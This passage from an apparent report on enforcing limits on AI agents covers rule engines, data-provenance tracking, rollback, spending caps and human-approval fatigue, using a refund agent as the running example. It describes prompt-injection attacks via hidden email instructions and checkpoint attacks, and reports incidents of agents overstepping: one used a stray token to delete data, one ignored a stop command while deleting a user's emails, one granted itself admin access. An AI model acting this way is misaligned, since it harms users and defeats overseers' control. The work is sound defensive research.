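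*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and an action to enforce. For example, a bank transfer could trigger a check of whether the recipient is a family member, and if not, the software would ask the user to confirm. The software could also stop the run, carry out a preset action or have the model review its own plan.

The team tested hand-written rules on a coding agent with 750 risky instructions. The headline result is that the rules stopped more than 90% of unsafe runs. In the detailed results, the agent ran code in 422 cases and the rules flagged 333 of them (79%). The share rises to 91% without the 58 cases from two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the requested fault. Human reviewers judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless, so about one alarm in six was false.

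In tests with agents controlling a robotic arm, the rules prevented every hazardous task. They also reduced the share of safe tasks completed from 58.62% to 54.26%, a relative drop of about 7%. Checking a rule took 1 to 3 milliseconds, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for an average run.

These results show that code can express rules against known dangers. They are weaker evidence about unknown dangers, because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they caught 87% of the risky code. Some of its rules covered only the files named in the examples, and others blocked too much. One meant to prevent damage from spilled liquids banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

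*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a model write a separate set of rules for each task and blocks every tool call that no rule allows. If a user asks the agent to summarize recent emails and post the summary on Slack, the rules allow reading emails and posting to that user's Slack account. If one of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the system blocks the attempt, because no rule allows the agent to send email.

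The agent may discover partway through that it needs another tool, so the model can propose new rules during the run. The danger is that a hostile email could persuade the model to propose a bad one. A solver, which is a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, therefore compares the old rules with the new. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the old rules allow and A(P′) the set that the new ones allow, the change takes effect automatically only if

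A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new rules may allow only what the old rules already allowed. Lowering a refund limit from $100 to $50 passes this test. Raising it to $200 fails and needs approval, because the solver can find a call, such as a $150 refund, that only the new rules allow.

The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks with hidden hostile instructions, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. In these tests, every proposed rule change was approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded, and only 6% of rule changes needed a decision.

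The main tests used GPT-4o, which is now old. Newer models resist these attacks better on their own, so enforcement adds less. With Claude Sonnet 4, for example, it cut the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%. *Bounded Agents* (2026) compares Progent with a newer system that also handles delegation between agents. Both blocked every attack, and agents completed a similar share of tasks under attack with either system. In banking, the share was 59.7% with Progent and 58.8% with the newer system.

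Progent's rules cover only the name and arguments of each tool call, so a fixed $100 limit would still let all five $90 refunds through. Several 2026 systems have rules that also consider earlier events. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, whose rules can follow a chain of events across several agents. A retailer could use such a rule to block a payment that relies on another agent's unverified claim that an item arrived broken.

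More expressive rules can take longer to enforce. *VIGIL* (2026) reports that its check takes 0.27 seconds but a full run takes 4.38 seconds, most of it spent on one model call that translates written instructions into logic. That delay would hardly matter for a refund handled by email, but it might annoy a customer in a live chat.

### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow tracking labels each piece of data with its source and restricts where it can go. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) is the best-known example for agents. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two models. One writes the plan from the user's request alone. The other reads untrusted material, such as emails, but can't use tools. A separate program carries out the plan, tracks the source of every value and checks the rules before each tool call.

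The refund system could label the destination account "order record" or "customer's attachment", depending on where it came from, and the rule could accept only accounts labeled "order record". An instruction in an attachment to send the money to a different account would then have no effect, even if the model followed it.

CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark. Tallam reports that it also reduced the share of tasks completed from 84% to 77%. That loss is less serious than it might seem for a system that handles dangerous data, but at 2,000 requests a day, a similar drop would leave staff with about 140 more requests to handle.

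The method also suits some tasks badly. A retailer learns from the customer whether a kettle arrived broken, so a rule that kept customers' text from influencing payments would block almost every refund. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which builds a similar system on firmer mathematical foundations, likewise finds that some kinds of task require weaker defences. It makes each exception explicit and also identifies holes in CaMeL's protection.

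CaMeL's rules apply to individual tool calls. *CaMeLoT* (2026) notes that they cannot naturally express requirements for a whole run, especially that something must eventually happen. For example, every paid refund must be followed by a confirmation email. Refusing tool calls can't ensure this, so another part of the system has to detect a missing email and send it.

### Models as judges

Some rules depend on meaning that ordinary code can't assess. Software can compare $80 with $42, but it can't easily tell whether a photograph shows a broken kettle or whether an email promises something the policy doesn't offer. A second model can make these judgements, but it is prone to many of the same errors as the first.

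*ToolGuardian* (2026) compares a model, logic rules and simpler hand-written checks on 20 scenarios. All three got every case right. However, the researchers designed the scenarios and rules together, and with only 20 cases, a perfect score is compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%. The model also used about 3,300 tokens per check, or 6.7 million a day at the retailer's volume, for verdicts that code could give with very little computation.

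Dedicated detectors have done worse in tests. Shi and colleagues tried three models trained to recognise hostile instructions, and all three missed many attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark and raised many false alarms.

A sensible compromise is to use a model's judgement as one input to fixed rules that make the decision. A model could estimate from the photograph how likely it is that the kettle is broken, and a rule could send anything below 90% to a clerk. The $100 limit would apply whatever the estimate, so a customer with a convincing fake photograph might still get $42, but not $4,200.

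Most of this evidence comes from deliberate attacks, and ordinary mistakes may be harder to stop. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested, on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, checks that run just before an action takes effect, and found that they made no significant difference. An agent that picks the wrong order when a customer has two may not break any rule. The retailer should therefore expect enforcement to limit what the agent can do wrong, but should not count on it to raise the share of requests the agent handles correctly.

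### A commercial policy service

Amazon Web Services (AWS) made its policy service for agents generally available in March 2026. An agent's requests pass through a gateway, where the service checks them against rules written in Cedar, an open-source policy language. *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* gives an example rule for a refund tool. The rule allows refunds below $1,000, so a $500 request succeeds and a $2,000 request fails. The service logs each decision and denies any request that no rule permits. A rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that permits it.

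The tutorial's rule is much too simple for production. The refund tool takes only an amount, so no rule can check whose order it is. The rule would also allow a refund of minus $50, since that is below $1,000. To keep the example short, the tutorial doesn't check who is calling the gateway, but it advises users to add that check in production. Another AWS example limits refunds to $500 and ties the permission to a named agent account.

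Users can also describe a rule in plain English and have the service draft it in Cedar. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, automated reasoning then checks for rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. This check can find two rules that contradict each other, but it can't detect that the retailer forgot to ask for a limit per customer.

Cedar evaluates one request at a time. The same request always gets the same answer, which makes decisions easy to audit, but Cedar can't describe a sequence of actions (InfoQ, 2026). AWS therefore added a second language, Dogwood, whose rules can count earlier actions, add up amounts or require one action before another. In one AWS example, an agent may transfer money only to an account it has looked up within the past hour.

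Dogwood could stop five $90 refunds in one conversation. But AWS limits the history to a single session, and the retailer's own software decides which requests belong to a session. Five refunds in five sessions would not be counted together. The retailer would still need to keep each customer's total in its own database and check it, for example inside the refund tool.

This kind of enforcement is spreading quickly. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) explains that NVIDIA is adopting Cedar for the software that confines its agents, partly because a program can reliably compare two Cedar policies. In December, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on another AWS service, which uses automated reasoning to block tool calls that violate a company's policies.

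### The five-plane architecture

A single tool call can pass through several security systems, each with its own rules. The network controls which services the agent can reach, the login system controls its credentials, and the database controls which records it can read. Each may approve its part without information about the agent's overall goal. Tallam proposes making the decision once, with all the relevant information, and having the other systems carry it out.

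| Plane | Role | In a $42 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Decides, using the agent's plan, its chain of authority and the session so far | Approves one refund of $42 on order 7731 |
| Network | Controls connections | Opens a connection to the payment service only |
| Identity | Issues credentials | Provides a short-lived credential for that refund |
| Endpoint | Checks the machine running the action | Confirms that it is an approved server |
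| Data | Controls access to records | Shows only this customer's order |

When one agent delegates to another under Tallam's design, the last agent in the chain has only the permissions that everyone before it also had. Suppose a supervisor can refund up to $500 on any product, a planning agent up to $200 on kitchen goods, and a payment agent up to $100 on any product. A refund that passes through all three is limited to $100 and to kitchen goods.

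The reasoning plane can also intervene at seven points in a run: when the agent forms a plan, retrieves information, chooses a tool, fills in its arguments, carries out the action, receives the result and records what happened. Stopping a bad plan at the first point takes little effort, but once the agent has carried out the action, the only option is to undo or offset it.

The architecture is mostly untested. A prototype of the decision component reached a verdict in less than ten microseconds, though looking up an order would normally take much longer. Tallam argues that the design is correct but gives no formal proof, and leaves a full test with live agents to future work. Centralising the decision also creates a risk. If the reasoning plane wrongly approves a refund, the other four planes will mostly help to carry out the mistake, whereas independent checks might have caught it. Retailers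 that adopt the design would benefit from keeping at least one separate limit in the payment system.

### Gaps in the rules and ways around them

A checkpoint can enforce only the rules it has. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent on this point because its guarantees depend on people writing correct and complete rules by hand. Denying everything that no rule allows is a good partial solution, since a new tool stays unavailable until someone writes a rule for it. But this doesn't stop an agent from using a permitted tool in an unexpected way, such as splitting one refund into five. Teams usually find those gaps through testing or after an incident.

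The checkpoint also has to be the only route to the action. AWS's service covers only traffic that passes through its gateway, and Progent's easiest installation method misses tools built into the agent. The PocketOS agent used a token it found in an unrelated file, so a checkpoint on its official tools would have missed the request. Agents that can run code are the hardest case, because a short script can contact a service directly. The best defense is to make the service reject any request that doesn't come from the checkpoint, and to run the agent's code in a sandbox that can connect only to the checkpoint.

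Some actions go wrong after approval. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,000 simulated robot trials in which its system intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. Several simpler filters did equally well at that stage. But when conditions changed during an approved action, robots with only an initial check always continued unsafely, while those that software kept monitoring did so 22.2% of the time. A batch of 500 refunds poses a similar problem if the checkpoint approves it as one action, so each payment should get its own check.

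### Wrongful refusals

Strict rules can also block harmless work. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applied formal rules about sequences of actions to recorded agent runs, including 36,700 from AgentDojo. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) notes that general-purpose versions of these rules fired on 29.3% of harmless runs. At that rate, the retailer would wrongly stop almost 600 requests a day. Rules written for a particular job should do better, but they take more work to write and maintain.

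The usual precaution is to run new rules first in a mode that records which actions they would have refused but lets those actions proceed. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes such a mode, and Kaptein and colleagues recommend the same approach. The retailer could run the 30-day limit this way for two weeks and count how many honest customers it would have sent to a clerk. However, the trial can't show how the agent will react to real refusals. The agent may give up on a valid request or look for another way to complete it, so staff need to keep watching after they start enforcing the limit.

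### When the checker itself fails

If the checkpoint stops responding, the system can let actions through (fail open) or block them (fail closed). Kaptein and colleagues argue that failing closed is the only acceptable default where regulation requires the guarantees, and Tallam's design also fails closed. Failing open gives an attacker a reason to overload the checkpoint.

For refunds, failing closed is fairly clearly the better choice. The retailer handles about 83 requests an hour, so an hour's outage would delay about 83 refunds. If the system failed open, the agent could pay out any amount on each of them. A second copy of the checkpoint would make outages rarer.

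The same setting may not suit every tool. Looking up a delivery date is low-risk, so the retailer might let the agent keep doing it under the last known rules. Blocking an action that prevents harm, such as freezing a stolen account, can itself be dangerous. The retailer should choose the setting for each tool in advance and test it by switching the checkpoint off, since an untested timeout setting could let everything through.

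## How is the damage from a wrong action limited?

Some wrong actions will pass every rule, such as a $42 refund to a customer who reports an intact kettle as broken. The right way to limit the harm depends on whether someone can undo the action and whether the damage comes from one action or builds up over many.

### Can someone undo it?

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes, each with a default policy. The examples here apply the classes to a retailer.

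| Class | What undoing it takes | Example | Default policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Looking up an order | Act alone |
| Restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state | Editing an internal case note | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | Adding store credit that staff can deduct again | Ask, or act within an approved budget |
| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Locking a customer's account | Ask every time |
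| Irreversible | Nothing will undo it | Emailing one customer's address to another | Never act alone |

An action can be undone exactly only if the system holds a full record of the earlier state, the agent already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Even then, undoing an action can cause new harm. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests on text files, restoring a saved copy erased a colleague's later edits every time.

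Payments are hard to classify. A refund seems compensable, since the retailer can charge it back, but *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists moving funds as irreversible. The answer probably depends on timing, because the retailer can cancel a refund without loss before the money leaves, but afterwards recovery depends on the bank and the customer. Holding each refund for an hour would make mistakes caught in that time easy to reverse, but would slow the service slightly.

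The classes also leave out how serious an action is. Waghmare and Sufi treat any message deliberately sent to outsiders as irreversible, so under a strict reading a person would have to approve every confirmation email. They accept that reversibility can't replace a judgement of severity. An email built from a fixed template with only the order number and amount could do little harm, so the retailer could reasonably let the agent send it without approval.

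Public reports suggest that serious damage is often permanent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 reports of coding agents misusing files. Where the researchers could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% of cases involved some permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to fix. People are more likely to report disasters, so permanent loss probably makes up a smaller share of incidents in ordinary use.

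### Limiting what one action can reach

A sandbox restricts the files and services that an agent's code can touch. Zhong and colleagues found that sandboxes often blocked legitimate tests and builds, yet still let agents delete project files or leak any credentials stored in the sandbox. When a sandbox blocked a command, the harness offered to rerun it outside, and repeated offers pushed users to switch the protection off.

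YoloFS, a system built by Zhong and colleagues, lets the agent work freely but keeps its changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them. The agent can inspect the effects of each command and return to an earlier state. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the changes seemed to fit the task, so the agents left them for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) and interrupted users less.

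Simpler rollback systems can miss failures that return no error. The prototype in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) copies the files before a risky command and restores them if the command returns an error. A command that successfully deletes the wrong file returns no error, so the prototype doesn't restore the file. Restoring files also can't take back a request already sent to another service, and a refund agent does most of its work through such requests.

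Credentials limit what an agent can do in those other services. A narrow credential might permit one refund of up to $100 on one order. A short-lived one might expire after five minutes, so anyone who finds it in a log the next day can't use it. Expiry doesn't protect against fast mistakes such as the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds. It also does little if the agent can issue itself a new credential at any time.

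Agents that set up access for others can also grant too much. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic describes a case where staff asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and an automated check caught the mismatch.

Keeping test and live data apart protects live data from mistakes made during testing. The test system needs its own database, payment account and credentials, because a separate name or folder won't stop it from reaching live data with a credential that works in both places. The simplest check is to try to reach live data from the test system and confirm that the attempt fails. Even a separate test system may leak customer records or email real people if developers copy real records into it to make the tests realistic.

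### Caps and automatic cut-offs

A spending cap limits total harm even when each action looks acceptable on its own. Suppose the refund agent normally pays out $80,000 a day, or about $3,300 an hour, and the retailer caps it at $5,000 an hour. If a faulty update made it pay $100 on every request, it would spend about $8,300 an hour and reach the cap after 36 minutes.

If the cap resets every hour, the agent could still pay out $120,000 in a day. Reaching the cap should therefore stop payments until a person investigates. The cap would also miss smaller faults. An update that made 5% of refunds wrong, at $60 each, would add only $250 an hour. A cap low enough to catch that would stop payments whenever business was busy.

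An automatic cut-off stops or restricts a system when a warning sign passes a set level. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, has a classifier that blocks risky actions. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This works only for problems that the classifier detects. To catch silent failures, the retailer needs signals from outside the agent, such as confirmation emails with no matching payment or a sudden change in the share of requests approved.

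The cut-off should act on the payment system, because a message telling the agent to stop may not work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. The cut-off should still let the agent send confirmations for refunds it has already paid, or customers may request those refunds again.

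### Releasing a new version gradually

A canary release gives a new version a small share of traffic before everyone gets it. Suppose the faulty update that makes 5% of refunds wrong goes to everyone, and someone notices after six hours. At 2,000 requests a day, about 500 arrive in that time:

500 × 0.05 × $60 = $1,500

If the new version gets only 5% of the traffic, it handles 25 requests in those six hours:

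25 × 0.05 × $60 = $75

However, the canary would probably produce only one or two errors in six hours, and there is a 28% chance (0.95 to the power of 25) that it would produce none. If the retailer noticed the fault only after 25 errors, the canary would take five days to reveal it and the errors would cost the same $1,500. A canary saves the most when the time it takes to notice a fault doesn't depend on the number of errors, for example when customers take hours to complain or staff compare payments once a day.

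Checking every canary refund by hand speeds up detection. If the old version gets 1% of refunds wrong, the retailer could set an alarm for an unusual number of errors.

| Length of canary | Alarm goes off at | Chance of catching the faulty version | Chance of a false alarm if the error rate is still 1% | Expected loss from the faulty version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours (25 requests) | 2 errors | 36% | 3% | $75 |
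| 1 day (100 requests) | 4 errors | 74% | 2% | $300 |
| 2 days (200 requests) | 6 errors | 94% | 2% | $600 |

A two-day canary would therefore usually catch the fault with less than half the damage of a six-hour full release. These figures assume requests are independent and the canary gets a random sample of them. If it serves only one region or only small orders, it may miss faults that affect other requests.

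Another option is to run the new version on all requests without letting it pay anyone, and compare its decisions with the old version's. Six hours of this would produce about 25 wrong decisions to find, with no money lost. It can't show how customers respond or whether the agent can handle a failed payment, so a canary is still useful afterwards. Neither method is enough for an agent that could delete a database, because a single bad action in the canary could do all the damage.

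### Narrowing the job: Waymo's freeway pause

When a system fails in one part of its job, the operator can stop using it for that part and keep the rest running. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, did this in November 2026. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered a stretch of freeway closed for active construction, and that a separate incident involved highway patrol vehicles. California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's freeway driving on 11 November. Waymo then voluntarily paused freeway rides in its other markets but kept its service on city streets.

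According to Waymo's own analyses, its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But that average can be good even if the cars have a serious problem at construction sites, which probably account for very few of their miles.

Waymo also issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that one concerned cars entering closed freeway lanes and the other concerned cars failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. The freeway pause keeps the cars away from closed freeway lanes, but it helps less with hand signals because police also direct traffic on city streets.

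Restricting what a system is allowed to do gives developers time to fix it but doesn't show that the fix works. Waymo had taken corrective steps after similar incidents in May, and CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* covers an earlier recall for the same kind of failure. The November restriction stays in place until Waymo shows that its fix works.

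The retailer could narrow its agent's job in the same way. In the earlier example, the agent failed on 5% of requests that depended on a photograph and 0.1% of the rest. Giving the 200 daily photograph requests to staff would cut the agent's failures from about 12 a day to two.

### The case for human approval

Most other limits take effect too late for irreversible actions, so companies often have a person approve each such action first. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Lorica (2026) reports in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* that agents at Duke Energy coordinate simulations of the electrical grid while engineers make the decisions.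 Lyft sends sensitive cases involving fraud or safety to people. Most such accounts come from the companies or their vendors.

Yan's 2026 experiment offers some support for having people approve each action separately. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Those who approved actions one at a time blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. They spotted some risks better than others, with only 21% letting the agent post publicly that they were travelling but 88% letting it phone the airport.

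A second group, which set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that the agent asked about. Asking people to decide later therefore gave them more control in principle but little extra protection.

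### When approval becomes a formality

Anthropic's results are much less encouraging. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time. Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943.

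Anthropic published these figures while making the classifier the default in its own product, and the testers were not protecting their own work, but the gap is too large to dismiss. Yan's participants probably did better because they saw a few plain descriptions of actions, more than a third of which were out of bounds. Anthropic's testers were looking for one dangerous command in a long series of mostly routine ones, which is closer to production.

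Reviewers also struggle when an error leaves no visible sign. In Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 programmers worked with a coding agent that sometimes introduced defects. They readily noticed defects that made the supplied checks fail. When the checks passed, they fixed only 28 of 71 defects, and in 79% of the misses they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects that passed the checks, and beginners fixed 17%. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

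A clerk approving refunds would face the same difficulty. The clerk can easily see that $450 is too much for a $42 kettle, but if the agent has looked up the wrong order and the approval screen shows only that order, the request will look correct.

Many users stop reading permission requests or turn them off. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, but users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 48% of software practitioners said they read requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. However, 77% said they looked more closely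 at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

Asking for review more often can therefore make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is reliable for the first 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. In the simulation, 42% of dangerous actions got through when the system sent 64% of all actions for review, and 57% got through when it sent all of them. The result depends on the assumption that reviewers tire, which Turan did not test on real people, but the decline among Anthropic's testers makes it plausible. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding one harmful request among many routine ones.

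*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long-term supervision also erodes the skills it depends on, because people who no longer do a job become worse at judging it. The paper recommends rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and keeping them in practice. The retailer might have its clerks handle some refunds from start to finish each week.

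The number of approval requests matters too. At one minute each, approving all 2,000 refunds would take 33 hours of staff time a day, and the clerks would probably start approving them without checking. If the agent asked about only the riskiest 60, a clerk could spend five minutes on each and finish in five hours. The screen should show the photograph, the price and the customer's order history, taken directly from the retailer's records. To test whether the clerks are checking, the retailer could add 20 deliberately wrong requests a month, connected to a dummy payment account. If the clerks approve most of them, the retailer should rely on caps and payment delays instead.

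## How does an organisation recover after a failure?

When rules, caps and clerks fail to stop a wrong action, the organisation has to repair the damage. Software can repeat a failed step, continue an interrupted run, restore earlier data or offset a bad action with a new one. People have to do the rest, such as deciding to stop the agent and telling customers what happened.

### Retrying without paying twice

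When a payment to a customer times out, retrying it can pay them twice, while giving up may leave them unpaid. The usual solution is to make the request idempotent, meaning that sending it several times has the same effect as sending it once.

Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains how the large payment company does this. The client attaches a unique key to each request. Stripe saves its response to the first request with that key and returns it for any repeat, without making the payment again. If a later request has the same key but a different amount, Stripe returns an error.

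The protection can expire, because version 1 of Stripe's interface keeps keys for at least 24 hours and may then delete them, according to Stripe's *Advanced error handling*. Reusing a deleted key can trigger a new payment. A server error also leaves the outcome unknown, and repeating the request only returns the saved error, so staff have to look up the refund before anyone tries again. The harness should save the key before it sends the request, because a key held only in memory is lost in a crash.

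Agents make retries harder to control. An ordinary program repeats the same request, but a model may respond to an error by writing a new tool call. If the harness creates a new key for every call, Stripe will treat the second call as a new refund. Deriving the key from the case number and the item is safer, because further attempts in the same case will then have the same key. If the first call is for $80 and the second is for $42, the mismatch produces an error and a person can investigate. After 24 hours, the retailer has to rely on its own record of refunds paid or reserved, which the rule check already uses.

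### Resuming an interrupted run

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a run's state. If the harness crashes, it can load the latest checkpoint and continue instead of starting again. But a checkpoint usually saves only the agent's logical state (what it knew), so loading one doesn't undo the effects of commands that have already run. *DeltaBox* (2026) notes this limitation in two common agent frameworks, LangGraph and LangChain.

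Suppose the harness saves a checkpoint, pays a $42 refund and crashes before saving again. When the run resumes, the agent has no record of the payment and may request it a second time. To prevent this, the harness should record each action before carrying it out and record the result afterwards. On resuming, it can reuse any recorded result. If the refund is recorded without a result, the harness has to check the payment system to find out whether it went through.

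*Cordon* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) sets out rules of this kind for a crash. The system automatically cancels any action the agent had prepared but not started. If a command had started and the records are incomplete, a person must review the case. The system doesn't resend a message that may already have gone out unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

Resuming can also be a security risk. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) cites earlier work on two attacks that exploit restored checkpoints. One makes an agent repeat a completed action. The other is called "authority resurrection" and, judging by the name, uses an old checkpoint to bring back permissions the agent no longer has. The retailer should therefore cancel credentials at the payment system, where restoring the agent's state can't reactivate them.

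### One refund that goes half wrong

Rollback returns data to an earlier state. When an action can't be erased, compensation offsets it with a new one. In 1987, database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a systematic form of compensation called a saga. A saga divides a long job into short steps and gives each step an action that reverses its effects. If a step fails, the system runs the reversing actions for the steps already completed.

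The refund agent's work shows where each method applies. A customer reports a broken kettle, and the agent and harness go through four steps:

1. At 10:02 the agent changes the internal case note to "refund approved".
2. At 10:03 the payment service refunds $42.
3. A few seconds later the customer gets an email confirming the refund.
4. At 10:04 the harness tries to mark the kettle as refunded in the order database, and the update fails.

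The right repair depends on why the update failed. If the database was briefly unavailable, the refund was correct and the harness only has to repeat the update. Reversing the payment would take money from a customer who is owed it. But if the database rejected the update because a clerk had sent a replacement kettle the day before, the customer should not have received a refund as well.

| Part of the job | If the database was unavailable | If the customer already had a replacement | Type of repair in the second case |
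|---|---|---|---|
| Case note | Keep it | Restore the earlier version | Rollback |
| $42 payment | Keep it | Cancel it in time, charge the customer or accept the loss | Compensation |
| Email | Keep it | Send a second email explaining the mistake | Correction only |
| Order record | Repeat the update | Leave it alone, since nothing changed | None |

The payment is the most urgent part. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, staff can cancel eligible card refunds in the dashboard within 30 minutes. After that, the business has to create a new charge to get the money back (Stripe, *Canceling a refund*). The programming interface can cancel only refunds that are waiting for the customer to do something (Stripe, *Cancel a refund*), so the harness usually can't cancel a card refund by itself, and a clerk has to do it within the 30 minutes.

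A new charge normally needs the customer's agreement, and it may fail. The retailer may sensibly decide that $42 isn't worth an argument. An agent should not make that decision case by case, because the same mistake could have affected hundreds of customers.

A better order of steps would have avoided most of this repair. If the harness reserves the refund in the order database first, it detects the replacement before any money moves. It can then make the payment, and finally send the email. The reservation is easy to roll back, and the customer gets a confirmation only when everything else has worked.

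### Automating compensation

Letting an agent work out its own repairs is risky just after a failure. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* that each retry complicates the conversation and makes a further mistake more likely. Their system uses ordinary code for most of the recovery. It logs every tool call and pairs each tool with one that reverses it, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight".

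When a tool call fails, RAC retries it if the fault looks temporary. If that doesn't work, it prompts a model for an alternative tool. As a last resort, it reverses the completed calls, starting with those that depend on earlier ones, and gives the agent a summary of the reversed calls. On complex problems, recovery methods that rely on a language model used from 1.5 to more than 8 times as much time and as many tokens as RAC.

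If RAC finds no reversing action for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. That assumption fails for the retailer's emails, which have side effects but no reversing action. RAC could report a complete rollback while the false confirmation remained in the customer's inbox, so someone has to mark such tools by hand.

### Holding actions back until the end

A database transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. Several research systems try to give agents something similar. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) has preliminary results for agents that work with data, while *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) and *Cordon* have more detailed tests.

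In Atomix, a small piece of code called an adapter specifies which records each tool can affect and whether its effects are reversible. Reversible actions, such as editing a database, run immediately. Atomix queues irreversible ones, such as emails and money transfers, and notifies the agent that they are queued. When the agent has finished a group of related actions, Atomix closes the group and checks that no earlier work on the same records is still in progress. It then runs the queued actions. If something has failed, it discards the queue and reverses the actions that have already run. In the kettle example, the failed order update would have stopped both the payment and the email.

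Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on the retail tasks of the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, using an older model, GPT-4.1. Each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. With Atomix, the agent completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leaving stray effects. Restoring a checkpoint and replaying the run did about as well, at 16 of 30 (53%), while most other methods reached only 0% to 7%.

The advantage over checkpoints appeared in tests with emails. Each method went through 500 runs in which an email should not have gone out:

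| Method | Emails wrongly sent |
|---|---|
| No transaction | 500 |
| Compensation after the fact | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and replaying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email tool wrongly classified | 300 |

Two older transaction methods also sent none, but they needed 30 to 50 lines of code for the email tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. The last row shows how much depends on the adapters. If a developer gives a tool the wrong class, the system has no basis for holding back the tool's actions.

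Cordon makes an agent's file changes in a separate copy and holds its outgoing messages in an outbox. It checks the whole job, including where the data in each message came from, before any of this takes effect. Chen and colleagues built 45 risky workflows, and Cordon stopped all 45 before they did damage, while checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14. Since the same team designed the workflows and the system, the result is better evidence that the method can work than of how often it would help in practice.

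The team tested rollback on five scripted failures, for a total of 15 trials. Cordon restored the files in a median of 4 milliseconds, and work could continue in every trial. The usual restore command in Git, the tool that most programmers use to track changes, left a median of 73 differences, and work could not continue in any trial. A more thorough Git clean-up succeeded in 12 trials. It failed in the other three because the agent had changed file permissions, which Git did not fully restore.

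Cordon also slows some work down. When a person approved every risky job, average task time, including the wait for approval, rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds. On ordinary τ-bench tasks, agents with Cordon succeeded about as often as agents without it.

Neither system can guarantee that actions in two outside services will either both succeed or both fail. If Atomix releases a payment and the email server then fails permanently, the payment has gone through without the email. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that no software running on top of the tools can prevent this, because the payment and email services would need a shared way to prepare their actions and confirm them together. Atomix can only retry, stop and record which action went through.

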